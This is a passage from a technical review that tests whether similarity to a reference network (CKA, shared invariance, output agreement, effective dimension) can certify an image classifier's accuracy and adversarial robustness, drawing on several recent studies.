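| 0.8 | 5 | 0.40 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 0.33 |

Umar and Laio conclude that stronger alignment does not necessarily go with better generalisation. They note that in the underparameterised regime, networks can have the same error but very different alignment, as in the last two rows. With very few examples, the better-aligned pair can have the larger error, as in the first two rows. Both comparisons depend on using absolute error. A higher SNR in this set-up means a stronger signal, which allows a larger absolute error, and the better-aligned pair has the lower relative error in both cases. The third and fourth rows are more convincing evidence because the SNR is the same in both. Doubling the number of examples raises the alignment from 0.30 to 0.40 but increases both the absolute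 and the relative error.

These comparisons are between two equally good or equally bad networks, whereas the auditor's reference should be better than the candidate. The same model also covers a reference that has learned the true weights exactly. In the underparameterised regime, the candidate's correlation $\rho$ with that reference then determines its accuracy exactly. Its excess error, meaning its error above the unavoidable noise, is $1/\rho^2-1$ times the variance of the signal, so a correlation of 0.95 implies an excess error of about 11 per cent of that variance.

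In the overparameterised regime, the ranking can still be wrong even with a perfect reference. With an SNR of 5, a candidate trained at $n/d$ = 0.8 has a correlation of 0.63 with the reference and an excess error of 5.0. A candidate trained at 0.4 has a lower correlation, 0.55, but an excess error of only 3.7. The first candidate's weights point in a better direction but are about twice as large as they should be. CCE ignores scale, so it does not detect such faults in a candidate's output layer. If the auditor refitted each candidate's output, the excess errors would be 3.0 and 3.5, and the alignment scores would rank the two correctly.

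Umar and Laio found similar curves in networks with a non-linear function. They also trained pairs of identical CIFAR-10 classifiers on separate sets of 100 to 25,000 photographs, with some of the labels replaced by random ones. Pairs with more false labels were less aligned in the last hidden layer. As the proposal would predict, alignment was lowest near the interpolation threshold, where the error on new photographs peaked. However, both networks in each pair had the same share of false labels, so the experiment doesn't show how a candidate with bad labels would score against a reference with good ones.

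### Shared training data

The two networks in Umar and Laio's CIFAR-10 experiment had no training photographs in common. The auditor can't assume that two models were trained on separate data, because developers often use the same public datasets. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how much shared data alone contributes to alignment.

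They built pairs of training sets class by class. For an overlap of 30 per cent, for example, 30 per cent of the images in every class were the same in both sets, and the rest appeared in only one. They trained two networks of the same design, one on each set, and compared them with CKA. For image classifiers they repeated this with ten random seeds. These are the approximate values on their fitted trend lines for ResNet18 classifiers:

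| Image collection | CKA with no shared images | CKA with all images shared |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Shared images raised CKA by about 0.12 in both collections. The rise was about 0.07 for small language models and almost zero for a network that learns to reconstruct images. The 2026 version of the study, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, describes the evidence as clear for classification and weaker for language generation. It also reports that adversarial examples transferred more easily between more similar vision models.

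Most of the similarity was present even without shared images, so it must come from something other than the individual examples, which is encouraging for the proposal. But a difference of 0.12 is large if the auditor wants to rank candidates. If one candidate scores 0.57 against the reference and another scores 0.47, the first may be more accurate, or its developer may have downloaded the same photographs as the reference's developer. If the training sets are equally large and varied, that overlap alone doesn't make either network better on new inputs.

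Shared tasks have a similar effect. Li, Vu and colleagues made images that combine a digit, a shape and a colour, then trained two networks on the same images and varied how much their labels overlapped. The overlap ranged from none, where one network named the shape and the other the digit, to complete, where both named all three attributes. Networks that shared more labels were more alike, and sharing both data and task had the strongest effect.

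Networks may also share errors learned from their training data. Morcos and colleagues trained networks to memorise the same images with the same wrong labels. The networks' final outputs were nearly identical on those images but diverged on test images. If the auditor's probe photographs came from a public collection that both developers had used, two digit readers could agree on them because both had learned the same labelling mistakes. Photographs the auditor took personally avoid this problem, but they don't remove the effect of shared training data on the hidden layers.

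### Why the experiments do not give a pass mark

Because the researchers controlled the training, these results can establish causes. In networks otherwise trained alike, shuffling the labels made the later layers less similar, and sharing images made them more similar. To use similarity as a check, the auditor would also need to know which score is high enough. The experiments don't establish a threshold, and Li, Vu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted one for a strong CKA score. They also acknowledge that they compared only networks of the same architecture.

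The scores also varied with the training images and network width, so a pass mark would have to account for both. A minimum CKA of 0.5 would fail the ResNet18 pairs trained on separate CIFAR-100 images and pass those trained on identical ones. A maximum distance of 0.4 on the scale used by Morcos and colleagues would fail their narrowest networks and pass their widest, regardless of label quality.

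An auditor could set a pass mark for digit classifiers that share the reference's design by training a few dozen of them, some on correct labels and some on partly incorrect ones, and recording how their similarity scores relate to their accuracy. This requires a labelled training set, and the result would apply only to candidates that resemble those classifiers in design, size and training. For a developer's unfamiliar design, the auditor would need scores and accuracies from networks that differ from the reference in design, size and training all at once.

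## Experiments with adversarially trained networks

The auditor also wants to know whether the digit reader can withstand deliberate attack. A robust reference helps with this only if robust networks have something in common that ordinary networks lack. Researchers usually make a network robust by adversarial training, which nests one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

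For each training image, an inner search looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most within the size limit $\epsilon$. An outer step then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed image correctly. Most of the experiments below measure the size of a perturbation by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A perturbation of length 3, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by less than 0.008, about two steps on the usual scale of 255.

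### Images reduced to what one network uses

In 2022 two research groups independently reported that robust networks resemble each other more than ordinary ones do. Both argued that ordinary probe images hide differences between networks. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of a neuron in one network that responds to cats' ears and a neuron in another that responds to cats' tails. Most photographs that show one also show the other, so the two neurons correlate strongly and CKA rates the networks as similar, although they rely on different parts of the image.

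The remedy is to build images that contain only the features one of the networks uses:

1. Pick a target image, say a cat, and a seed image from another class, say a toucan.
2. Record the target's activations in the last hidden layer of network A.
3. Change the seed's pixels by gradient descent until A's activations for it nearly match those recorded for the target.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, feed the resulting *inverted images* to both networks, and compute CKA.

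If A uses only tails, the procedure produces a toucan with a cat's tail. It doesn't add ears, because they would not bring A's activations closer to the target. A network that relies on ears then has none to detect, and the correlation between the two neurons disappears.

*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) reports an average CKA of 0.67 between nine ImageNet classifiers of different designs on ordinary validation images, and much lower values on inverted ones. It also found that similarity between different architectures rises as the networks become more robust, and concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, whatever their design. If that were right, the auditor would need only one robust reference for candidates of every architecture.

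### Shared invariances

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, use inverted images in a slightly different way. They start from random noise instead of a photograph and change it until the reference $r$ represents it almost exactly as it represents an original image. Then they check whether the candidate $c$ also treats the two images as the same. With $X$ for the original images, $X'$ for their inverted counterparts and $k$ for the number of repetitions, the score is

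$$\mathrm{STIR}(c\,|\,r)=\frac1k\sum_{X'}\mathrm{CKA}\big(c(X),\,c(X')\big)$$

CKA compares two representations from the candidate. The reference affects the score only through the choice of $X'$, so swapping the two networks can change it. An auditor could compute STIR without labels and would need gradients only from the reference.

Nanda and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and compared their last hidden layers on 1,000 training images. The last column shows how often the two networks gave the same answer on the inverted images.

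| Reference | Candidate | CKA on ordinary images | STIR | Output agreement on inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.56 to 0.61 | 35% to 52% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.94 | 89% to 90% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |

Two ordinary networks had the highest CKA of any pair, yet they often disagreed about images that one of them did not distinguish from the originals. A high CKA therefore indicates robustness only if the reference is robust. With a robust reference, both scores clearly separate a robust candidate from an ordinary one of the same design. This is some of the best evidence for the proposal's claim about robustness.

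The scores are less useful for grading how robust a candidate is. In a further comparison, Nanda and colleagues included a network whose adversarial training used one step in the inner search instead of ten:

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | STIR, with the ten-step network as reference | CKA with the ten-step network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 80.4% | 51.5% | – | – |
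| One step | 87.2% | 34.6% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The one-step network gets a third fewer images right under attack than the reference does, but its STIR of 0.93 is about the same as the score for two equally trained robust networks in the other experiment. CKA drops a little more, from 0.94 to 0.89. Both scores seem mainly to reflect whether a network has had some adversarial training. They also rank the most accurate network last, so a robust reference would mislead an auditor who used it to judge accuracy on ordinary images.

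Shared invariance also depends on the adversarial training method. Nanda and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with two variants, TRADES and MART. The resulting networks had similar accuracy both with and without attacks, but except for the standard and TRADES pair, they shared only moderate invariance, with STIR values around 0.5 across their layers. The ordinary network in the table had a similar score against a robust reference. A candidate trained with MART could therefore be as robust as the reference and still score about the same as an undefended network.

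Architecture had less effect on similarity when both networks had the same kind of adversarial training. Nanda and colleagues compared two sizes each of ResNet and VGG, and found high shared invariance across the two families when all the networks were robust. Among ordinary networks, the ResNets were mostly similar to each other. These results agree with Jones and colleagues' findings on ImageNet, although the images in CIFAR-10, which Nanda and colleagues used, are far smaller.

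All these figures come from inverted images that were not chosen to expose differences between the networks. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that the reference represents like the originals but the candidate represents as differently as possible, STIR fell below 0.1, even between two robust networks. Two robust networks can therefore have a high average score and still represent deliberately chosen images very differently. The low score does not prove that small perturbations would fool either network, because these images can differ from the originals by any amount.

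### Robust networks that give different answers

If robust networks were nearly universal, they should also make the same predictions on the same images. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, and checked whether the earlier finding depended on CKA or on ImageNet. They used seven architectures on ImageNet, four on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and seven on CIFAR-10. The training limits ranged from 0 (ordinary training) to 3 on the ImageNet data and to 1 on CIFAR-10. They compared only networks with the same training data and the same limit, and always used the last hidden layer. Besides CKA, they computed the Procrustes distance, the overlap of nearest neighbours and a measure based on topology.

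On ImageNet, all four similarity measures rose with robustness, consistent with the earlier finding. On the other two datasets, only the overlap of nearest neighbours showed a significant trend when similarity was measured on ordinary photographs. Similarity was high at every level of robustness on the 100-class subset, but not on CIFAR-10. When measured on inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets.

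The networks varied in quality, which may explain part of the CIFAR-10 result. Those trained with a limit of 1 classified between 57.5 and 86.1 per cent of clean images correctly, a much wider range than the ordinary networks' 81.5 to 94.2 per cent. The limit is also an imperfect indicator of robustness. On ImageNet, a DenseNet trained with a limit of 1 classified only 13.3 per cent of images correctly under attack, compared with 62.7 per cent for the version trained with a limit of 3.

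Average output agreement on ordinary photographs fell as robustness rose. This is evidence against the idea that one robust network can represent all the others, but it is weaker evidence that robust networks are less alike than ordinary ones, because adversarial training lowers accuracy and less accurate networks have more ways to disagree. Adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, for example, from 75.8 to 62.8 per cent. Two networks with unrelated errors would both be right on 57 per cent of photographs at the higher accuracy and 39 per cent at the lower one.

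Klabunde and colleagues found that the differences in accuracy did not force agreement down, since the networks could have agreed much more than they did. However, agreement did increase with robustness when measured relative to the range between its lowest and highest possible values. The researchers give this result little weight because the lowest value assumes that two networks overlap as little as possible in what they get right, which is unrealistic.

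If the disagreements came from the hidden layers, the most robust ImageNet networks should have had less similar activations for the photographs on which they disagreed. CKA, the Procrustes distance and the topological measure instead showed slightly higher similarity for those photographs. The overlap of neighbours was lower, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

Klabunde and colleagues then replaced the output layers of these networks with new ones, trained on the same hidden activations for 30 passes through the ImageNet training set. The networks with new output layers agreed with each other more often than the original robust networks or the ordinary ones did, except in pairs that included a ResNet-18, whose new output layer performed poorly. Agreement was higher even though the new layers were less accurate than the old ones and somewhat less robust.

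This shows in practice the gap between a fitted readout and the candidate's own output layer, which limits the theoretical guarantees. Readouts fitted to the hidden layers of robust networks can give similar answers, but the output layers their developers trained do not always do so. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that hidden layers may settle late in training, leaving the output layers too little time to converge. Whatever the cause, an auditor who finds high similarity to a robust reference should measure output agreement separately.

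### Clean and attacked images inside one network

Robustness might also be detectable without a reference network, because an attack should change a robust network's hidden activations less. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured this change in 48 small networks trained on handwritten digits. They compared each network's activations for 1,000 clean images with its activations for attacked versions of the same images, so their scores describe the stability of one network rather than the similarity between two.

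The main score is the average distance that an attack moves an image in the last hidden layer, divided by the typical distance between two clean images:

$$d=\frac{\frac1n\sum_{i}\|h_i^{adv}-h_i\|}{\mathrm{median}_{i,j}\,\|h_i-h_j\|}$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_i^{adv}$ are the positions of image $i$ before and after the attack. Ismalej and colleagues computed them in a three-dimensional summary of the layer. A value of 0.2 means that the attack moves an image by a fifth of its distance to a typical other image.

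Three of the networks were trained normally and the other 45 adversarially, using three kinds of attack at five strengths, with three random seeds for each combination. Ismalej and colleagues report that accuracy and stability can rank the same defences in opposite order. When they tested each network against the attack it was trained on, the networks trained on an attack labelled $\ell_\infty$ lost the least accuracy. But in the three strongest settings, these networks' activations moved the most on average across all three attacks, and the FGSM-trained networks' activations moved the least.

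The reversal comes from comparing different tests. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, whereas the $\ell_\infty$ attack in this study divides the gradient by its largest entry, so usually only one pixel moves that far. At the strongest setting the resulting perturbations had average lengths of 2.63 and 0.64. The networks trained on the weaker attack had an easy test for accuracy but faced all three attacks in the test for stability. If one looks at both scores for the same attack, the disagreement goes away:

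| Training | Attack in the test | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 17.3 | 0.13 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 32.6 | 0.21 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | FGSM | 72.1 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary | FGSM | 85.6 | 0.41 |

Against FGSM, training on the weaker attack reduced the loss of accuracy by 16 per cent and the displacement by 28 per cent compared with ordinary training, so the two scores are not proportional. An auditor who looked only at displacement would overestimate the benefit of that defence, because a shift in the activations lowers accuracy only when it changes the network's answer.

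The study is too small to support general conclusions about defences. Its networks had two hidden layers and were trained on 1,000 images, each result comes from three seeds, and every attack took a single step. The networks might rank differently under an iterated attack. Ismalej and colleagues' measure of stability is more useful to the proposal because it is obtained from the candidate alone, which avoids having to find a reference trained by the same method.

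### Slightly robust surrogates

If robust networks share features, this should affect which attacks transfer between them. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, varied the robustness of the surrogate and kept everything else the same. The surrogates were ResNet-50 classifiers that had undergone adversarial training with different limits. From each one, Springer and colleagues made adversarial examples for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 300 optimisation steps per image and changes of at most 16/255 per pixel. Each example had to make the target give one particular wrong label, which is much harder than causing any error at all. These are the success rates against some of the targets, none of which was adversarially robust by design:

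| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained with $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | Surrogate trained with $\epsilon$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50, second version | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT, a transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Spread over a whole photograph, a training limit of 0.1 amounts to only about a fifteenth of one brightness step per pixel value. Training with this limit still doubled the success rate against VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold against the transformer. Against convolutional networks, success peaked near this limit and declined at larger ones. The best surrogates for the two transformers in the table were more robust than those for the convolutional networks.

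Springer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the features each network uses. Ordinary networks use some features that a small perturbation can easily change and others that it cannot. A slightly robust surrogate seems to use features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, so an attack on it disturbs features that all of those networks rely on. A highly robust surrogate does not use the easily changed features, so an attack on it does not alter them. Jones and colleagues later reported an asymmetric overlap between robust and ordinary networks that fits this account, but the two studies are not fully independent because Springer and Kenyon took part in both.

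Springer and colleagues measured the overlap by making an image on one network and testing whether it produced a chosen set of hidden activations in another. Images made on slightly robust surrogates did this much better than those made on ordinary ones. This result helps explain the success rates. But the test itself measures whether attacks transfer, so it doesn't show that a similarity score computed beforehand on clean images would have predicted those rates.

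Smoothness could also explain the success rates. Adversarial training makes the loss change less abruptly around each image, so a perturbation made on an adversarially trained surrogate may depend less on details that the target does not share. The ensemble experiments in *TRS*, where smoothness was decisive, give this explanation some support. Both explanations may be partly right, since adversarial training changes both a network's features and its smoothness.

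Choosing surrogates by their CKA with an ordinary target on clean images would probably have favored the wrong networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Nanda and colleagues, an ordinary network had a CKA of 0.97 with another ordinary network and between 0.54 and 0.64 with robust ones. Springer and colleagues nevertheless found that robust surrogates worked better against ordinary targets on ImageNet, and they report consistent results on CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different networks and degrees of robustness.

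The success against ordinary targets fits the theoretical prediction that attacks made on a reference work best against candidates that resemble it but are more sensitive. The choice of surrogate matters just as much for adversarially trained candidates. Springer and colleagues also attacked networks adversarially trained with a perturbation limit of 3. Examples made on ordinary surrogates did not transfer to these networks, even though the perturbations were larger than those the targets had trained on. The success rate rose substantially as the surrogates became more robust. An auditor who tests such a candidate only with attacks made on ordinary networks will therefore overestimate its resistance, and should also make attacks on the robust reference.

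## Collections of pretrained models and accuracy

Outside controlled experiments, the reference and the candidate usually differ in several ways. Several research groups have therefore taken dozens of pretrained networks from public collections and checked whether the more accurate ones resemble each other.

### Seventy-eight vision models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models are converging on one way of representing the world. One argument is that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, so networks that can do more tasks have fewer ways to differ.

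They tested this on 78 vision models. For each model they fitted new linear readouts to 19 classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best score any of the 78 achieved on it. They grouped the models by performance on these tasks and measured the average nearest-neighbour overlap within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and ten neighbours per photograph. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

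Huh and colleagues found that overlap was higher in the groups that solved more tasks. The strongest models formed a tight cluster, while the weak ones were scattered.

The mix of models may explain part of this. Forty-nine of the 78 were ResNet-18s, which are small convolutional networks, and nearly all of these were trained on different image datasets, some synthetic. Another 17 were vision transformers, several of which shared training data. If the transformers filled the top group, as seems likely, they may have resembled each other because they shared a design and training data, not because they performed well.

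The trend also depends on the similarity measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They switched to a nearest-neighbour measure because CKA also depends on how far apart a model places unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and they doubt that this distance matters. Their reason is plausible, but they gave it after seeing the weak CKA result.

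### Average resemblance and the score of one candidate

Huh and colleagues compared each model with others of similar ability. The auditor instead must compare one candidate of unknown ability with one good reference. Accurate networks can resemble each other on average even if a candidate's similarity to a single reference does not predict its accuracy.

In the made-up example below, the reference and candidates A and B are all 98 per cent accurate, and C and D are 90 per cent accurate. C has the same design as the reference but was trained on too little data. A and B share a design that differs from the reference's.

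| Candidate | Accuracy | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 0.5 |
| B | 98% | 0.5 |
| C | 90% | 0.7 |
| D | 90% | 0.3 |

Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and C and D have a similarity of 0.2. The three accurate networks (A, B and the reference) then have an average pairwise similarity of 0.63, against 0.2 for the two weak ones, so the accurate networks are more alike. But the correlation between a candidate's accuracy and its similarity to the reference is zero, and an auditor who picked the candidate most similar to the reference would choose C.

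The choice of reference strongly affects the ranking here. With A as the reference, B scores 0.9 and the old reference scores 0.5. If the weak networks, C and D, each have a similarity of 0.35 or less with A, the auditor gets the correct ranking.

When weak networks differ widely from one another, their average similarity to the reference is limited. CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap are both cosines, so the average similarity between a large group of networks and any single reference cannot exceed the square root of the average similarity within the group. If weak networks average 0.2 with each other, they average at most about 0.45 with the reference. Individual weak networks can still score far higher, and an accurate candidate may not score above 0.45.

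In one comparison closer to the auditor's, Huh and colleagues measured how well various language models aligned with a single vision model, DINOv2, by giving the language models captions and DINOv2 the matching pictures. The better-aligned language models did better on a test of common sense, where the relationship was roughly linear, and on a test of school mathematics, where the gains came mostly at the high end. Larger language models tend to do better at nearly everything, so the result doesn't show that alignment predicts performance better than size does. Later researchers disagree about how firm the underlying trend is. It weakened with many more images, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative.

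### Similarity to the most accurate model

Yu, Ma and colleagues (ICML 2026) come closest to testing the proposal on finished models, in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*. They used the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy as the only reference and scored every other model against it. Most of their analysis covers ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks that borrows ideas from transformers, and they list 60 versions of it.

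Their alignment score comes from regression:

1. Feed the same photographs to both networks, and split the photographs into a training and a test part.
2. Reduce each network's final representation to its 300 strongest principal components.
3. Fit a ridge regression that predicts one network's components from the other's.
4. Measure on the test photographs what share of the variance the regression predicts. Repeat in the other direction and average the two.

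Models closer to the reference were more accurate on ImageNet and better predicted the brain activity of people looking at the same photographs. The correlations were somewhat weaker but still statistically significant when Yu and colleagues pooled 51 models from four families (20 ConvNeXts, 20 ResNets, 8 ResMLPs and 3 vision transformers).

This supports the claim about accuracy, since the setting is the one the proposal describes. But the setting is also favourable, because the reference belongs to the family that dominates the study, and the list of 60 includes its close relatives. One has the same design and pretraining, and seems to differ only in the image size used for its final training. Such relatives are bound to be both accurate and similar to the reference, which raises the correlation without helping an auditor assess an unfamiliar network.

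Model size could also explain part of the correlation. In the analysis of size by Yu and colleagues, the logarithm of the number of parameters (weights) had a correlation of 0.95 with ImageNet accuracy, and of no more than 0.62 with alignment. The usual way to allow for such a third quantity is the *partial correlation*. With $x$ for alignment, $y$ for accuracy and $z$ for size, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

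The partial correlation is zero when $r_{xy}$ equals the product of the other two correlations, which here is at most 0.95 × 0.62, or 0.59. Alignment and accuracy could therefore have a correlation as high as 0.59 even if alignment carried no information beyond size. The auditor can usually count a candidate's parameters in seconds.

Models also aligned much better with others in their own family than with models from other families, so a ResNet would tend to score lower against the ConvNeXt reference than an equally accurate ConvNeXt. Within the ResNet family, the more accurate models were still closer to the reference. On this evidence, the score is better suited to ranking several candidates of one design than to deciding whether a single candidate passes.

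### Whether local dimension explains both

Yu and colleagues think that a single property of a representation explains both alignment and accuracy. They call it *local intrinsic dimension*, and it measures in how many directions an input's near neighbours spread out. Let $T_j(z)$ be the distance from the point $z$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. The estimate from $K$ neighbours is

$$\hat m_K(z)=\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{T_K(z)}{T_j(z)}\right]^{-1}$$

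and the model's score is the average over all points. If the three nearest neighbours of a point lie at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms are 1.39 and 0.69, their mean is 1.04, and the estimated dimension is about 1. At distances 2, 3 and 4 it is about 2. The more dimensions there are, the more nearly equal the distances become.

Lower local dimension correlated with higher accuracy and closer alignment to the reference. These correlations were strongest for small neighbourhoods and weaker for large ones, where they changed sign in some of the checks with other estimators. Larger models and those pretrained on larger datasets tended to have lower local dimension.

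"Explain" is too strong a word for these results, which are separate correlations between pairs of quantities. If local dimension accounted for the link between alignment and accuracy, the link should disappear among models with the same local dimension. Showing this would require a partial correlation or a similar analysis. There is also evidence against the explanation, since the four families had similar local dimensions on average but alignment between families was low. Yu and colleagues accept that dimension alone cannot explain this gap. Local dimension may simply be another sign of a large model with a lot of training data.

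### The same models on other images

All these results depend on the images used as probes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that a representation depends on both the trained model and its input data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain their alignment.

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how much the images matter. They ran 64 vision models on 23 datasets and computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models, separately for each dataset. They also fitted a new linear classifier to every model on every dataset and recorded its accuracy. Then they checked whether more similar pairs had a smaller gap in accuracy:

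| Kind of images | Examples | Do similar models have similar accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of object (10 datasets) | ImageNet, CIFAR-100 | weakly on ImageNet, and it varies a lot |
| One kind of object (6) | flowers, cars, house numbers | yes, strongly |
| Structured (3) | textures, facial expressions | yes, strongly |
| Specialised (4) | tissue samples, retina scans, satellite images | weakly or not at all |

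On ImageNet, many pairs of highly accurate models were very unlike each other. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain many clues, including the background, so a network can succeed in several ways, while there are fewer ways to tell one flower from another.

The digit reader falls in the favourable group, since one of that group's six datasets consists of house numbers photographed from the street. Medical images fall in the unfavourable group, which is a problem for the proposal because their labels are expensive. The weak result for that group is not conclusive, though, because the models differed less in both similarity and accuracy on the specialised images, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation.

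Ciernik and colleagues also tested whether pairs of models that are similar on one dataset are similar on another. The correlation between the two sets of CKA scores averaged 0.76 over all pairs of datasets (standard deviation 0.12). The ranking of model pairs is therefore fairly consistent across datasets, but the scores themselves are not, so a pass mark set on public photographs may not suit photographs of cheques.

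How well the order carried over depended most on the training objective. The order was most stable among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least stable when one model had learned from labels and the other from pictures with captions. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a network to particular categories, and that its representation is less predictable for images outside them. They could not fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because all the caption-trained models had learned from hundreds of millions of images or more, and none from ImageNet.

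This study and the one by Huh and colleagues measured accuracy with a newly fitted readout, so a candidate with a faulty output layer would have passed both tests.

### Output agreement as a cheaper predictor

Agreement between the two networks' answers does not have this blind spot, and it comes with a simple guarantee. Let $a_r$ and $a_c$ be the accuracies of the reference and the candidate on some set of inputs, and $g$ the share of those inputs on which they give the same answer. One network can be right where the other is wrong only if their answers differ, so

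$$|a_c-a_r|\le 1-g$$

If the reference classifies 98 per cent of the auditor's photographs correctly and the candidate agrees with it on 95 per cent, the candidate classifies at least 93 per cent correctly. This holds whatever the models' hidden layers, designs or training. If all digits were equally common, the copy of the reference that swaps ones and sevens would agree with the reference on only about 80 per cent of the photographs, although it passes on every similarity score.

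The guarantee assumes that the reference is 98 per cent accurate on the new photographs. That figure comes from past work, and the reference may do worse here. If both networks read barred sevens as ones, for example, they agree on those photographs and are both wrong. If the 98 per cent does hold, low agreement also limits what the candidate's accuracy can be. Suppose the networks agree on only 60 per cent of the photographs. The reference is right on nearly all of the rest, so the candidate is wrong on nearly all of them, and its accuracy must lie between 58 and 62 per cent.

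Another method does without a reference of known quality. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, relate a network's error to how often it disagrees with a second network from the same training procedure. Suppose that, for a certain kind of image, a share $p_k$ of the networks that the procedure can produce would answer $k$. Suppose also that the procedure is *calibrated*, so that $k$ is the correct answer for the same share $p_k$ of such images. Then

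$$P(\text{two networks disagree})=1-\sum_k p_k^2=P(\text{one network is wrong})$$

Suppose nine networks in ten answer "seven" for an image and the rest answer "one". Two networks picked at random then disagree with probability 18 per cent. If, among images that divide the networks this way, "seven" is correct 90 per cent of the time and "one" 10 per cent, a network picked at random is also wrong with probability 18 per cent. Under this condition, the rate of disagreement on unlabelled photographs estimates the error rate.

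The condition fails exactly when all the networks make the same mistake, because disagreement is then zero no matter how large the error is. A procedure can be calibrated on images like its training data and badly miscalibrated on unfamiliar ones, which are the auditor's main worry. The method also needs a second copy of the candidate from its developer. An older reference with a different design and different training data cannot replace that copy, because the argument requires both networks to come from the same procedure.

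According to Ciernik and colleagues' summary of *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), pairs of ImageNet classifiers that agree more often than other pairs on ordinary images also tend to agree more often on images from a different source. Agreement can therefore help predict how accuracy will change with the images, but only where accuracy on the new images rises in step with accuracy on the old ones. A tester without labels for the new images cannot check this condition directly.

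### The geometry of the candidate alone

A tester can also look for signs of quality in the candidate's own activations and leave out the reference. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, uses the *effective dimension*, which counts how many directions contribute noticeably to a layer's variance. With $\lambda_i$ for the variances of the principal components, it is

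$$\mathrm{EffDim}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Ten equal variances give a value of 10, and a single dominant variance gives a value close to 1. If we treat the two neurons in each toy network from the earlier sections as one layer, the value is 36/28 = 1.29 for F and 49/47 = 1.04 for G.

Yadav computed this for 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, using 2,000 images per model and no labels. The models' accuracies ranged from 58.1 to 85.8 per cent. *Total compression* in the table is the logarithm of the last layer's effective dimension divided by the first layer's.

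| Quantity, measured on ImageNet | Correlation with accuracy | Same, allowing for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension of the last layer | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Total compression | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| Number of layers | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The figure of 0.75 in Yadav's abstract is the partial correlation for the last layer's effective dimension on CIFAR-10 images; on ImageNet it is 0.67. In the last row of the table, the number of layers, which can be counted without any images, predicts accuracy about as well as either geometric quantity. Yadav controlled for model size but not family, so part of each correlation may again reflect differences between families.

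The direction of the effect varies too. Among eight language models trained to judge whether a film review is positive, those with a higher effective dimension tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.96). Yadav also added random noise to the last hidden layer of image classifiers. In a ResNet18, this raised the effective dimension from 9.8 to about 229 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Anyone relying on the trend among the 52 models would have rated the noisy network far above the original.

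The noise experiments are weak evidence that geometry causes accuracy, though Yadav treats them as proof. Noise can damage a network's answers directly and raise the effective dimension as a side effect. When Yadav instead removed the lowest-variance directions, keeping at least 90 per cent of the variance, the effective dimension fell slightly and accuracy hardly changed.

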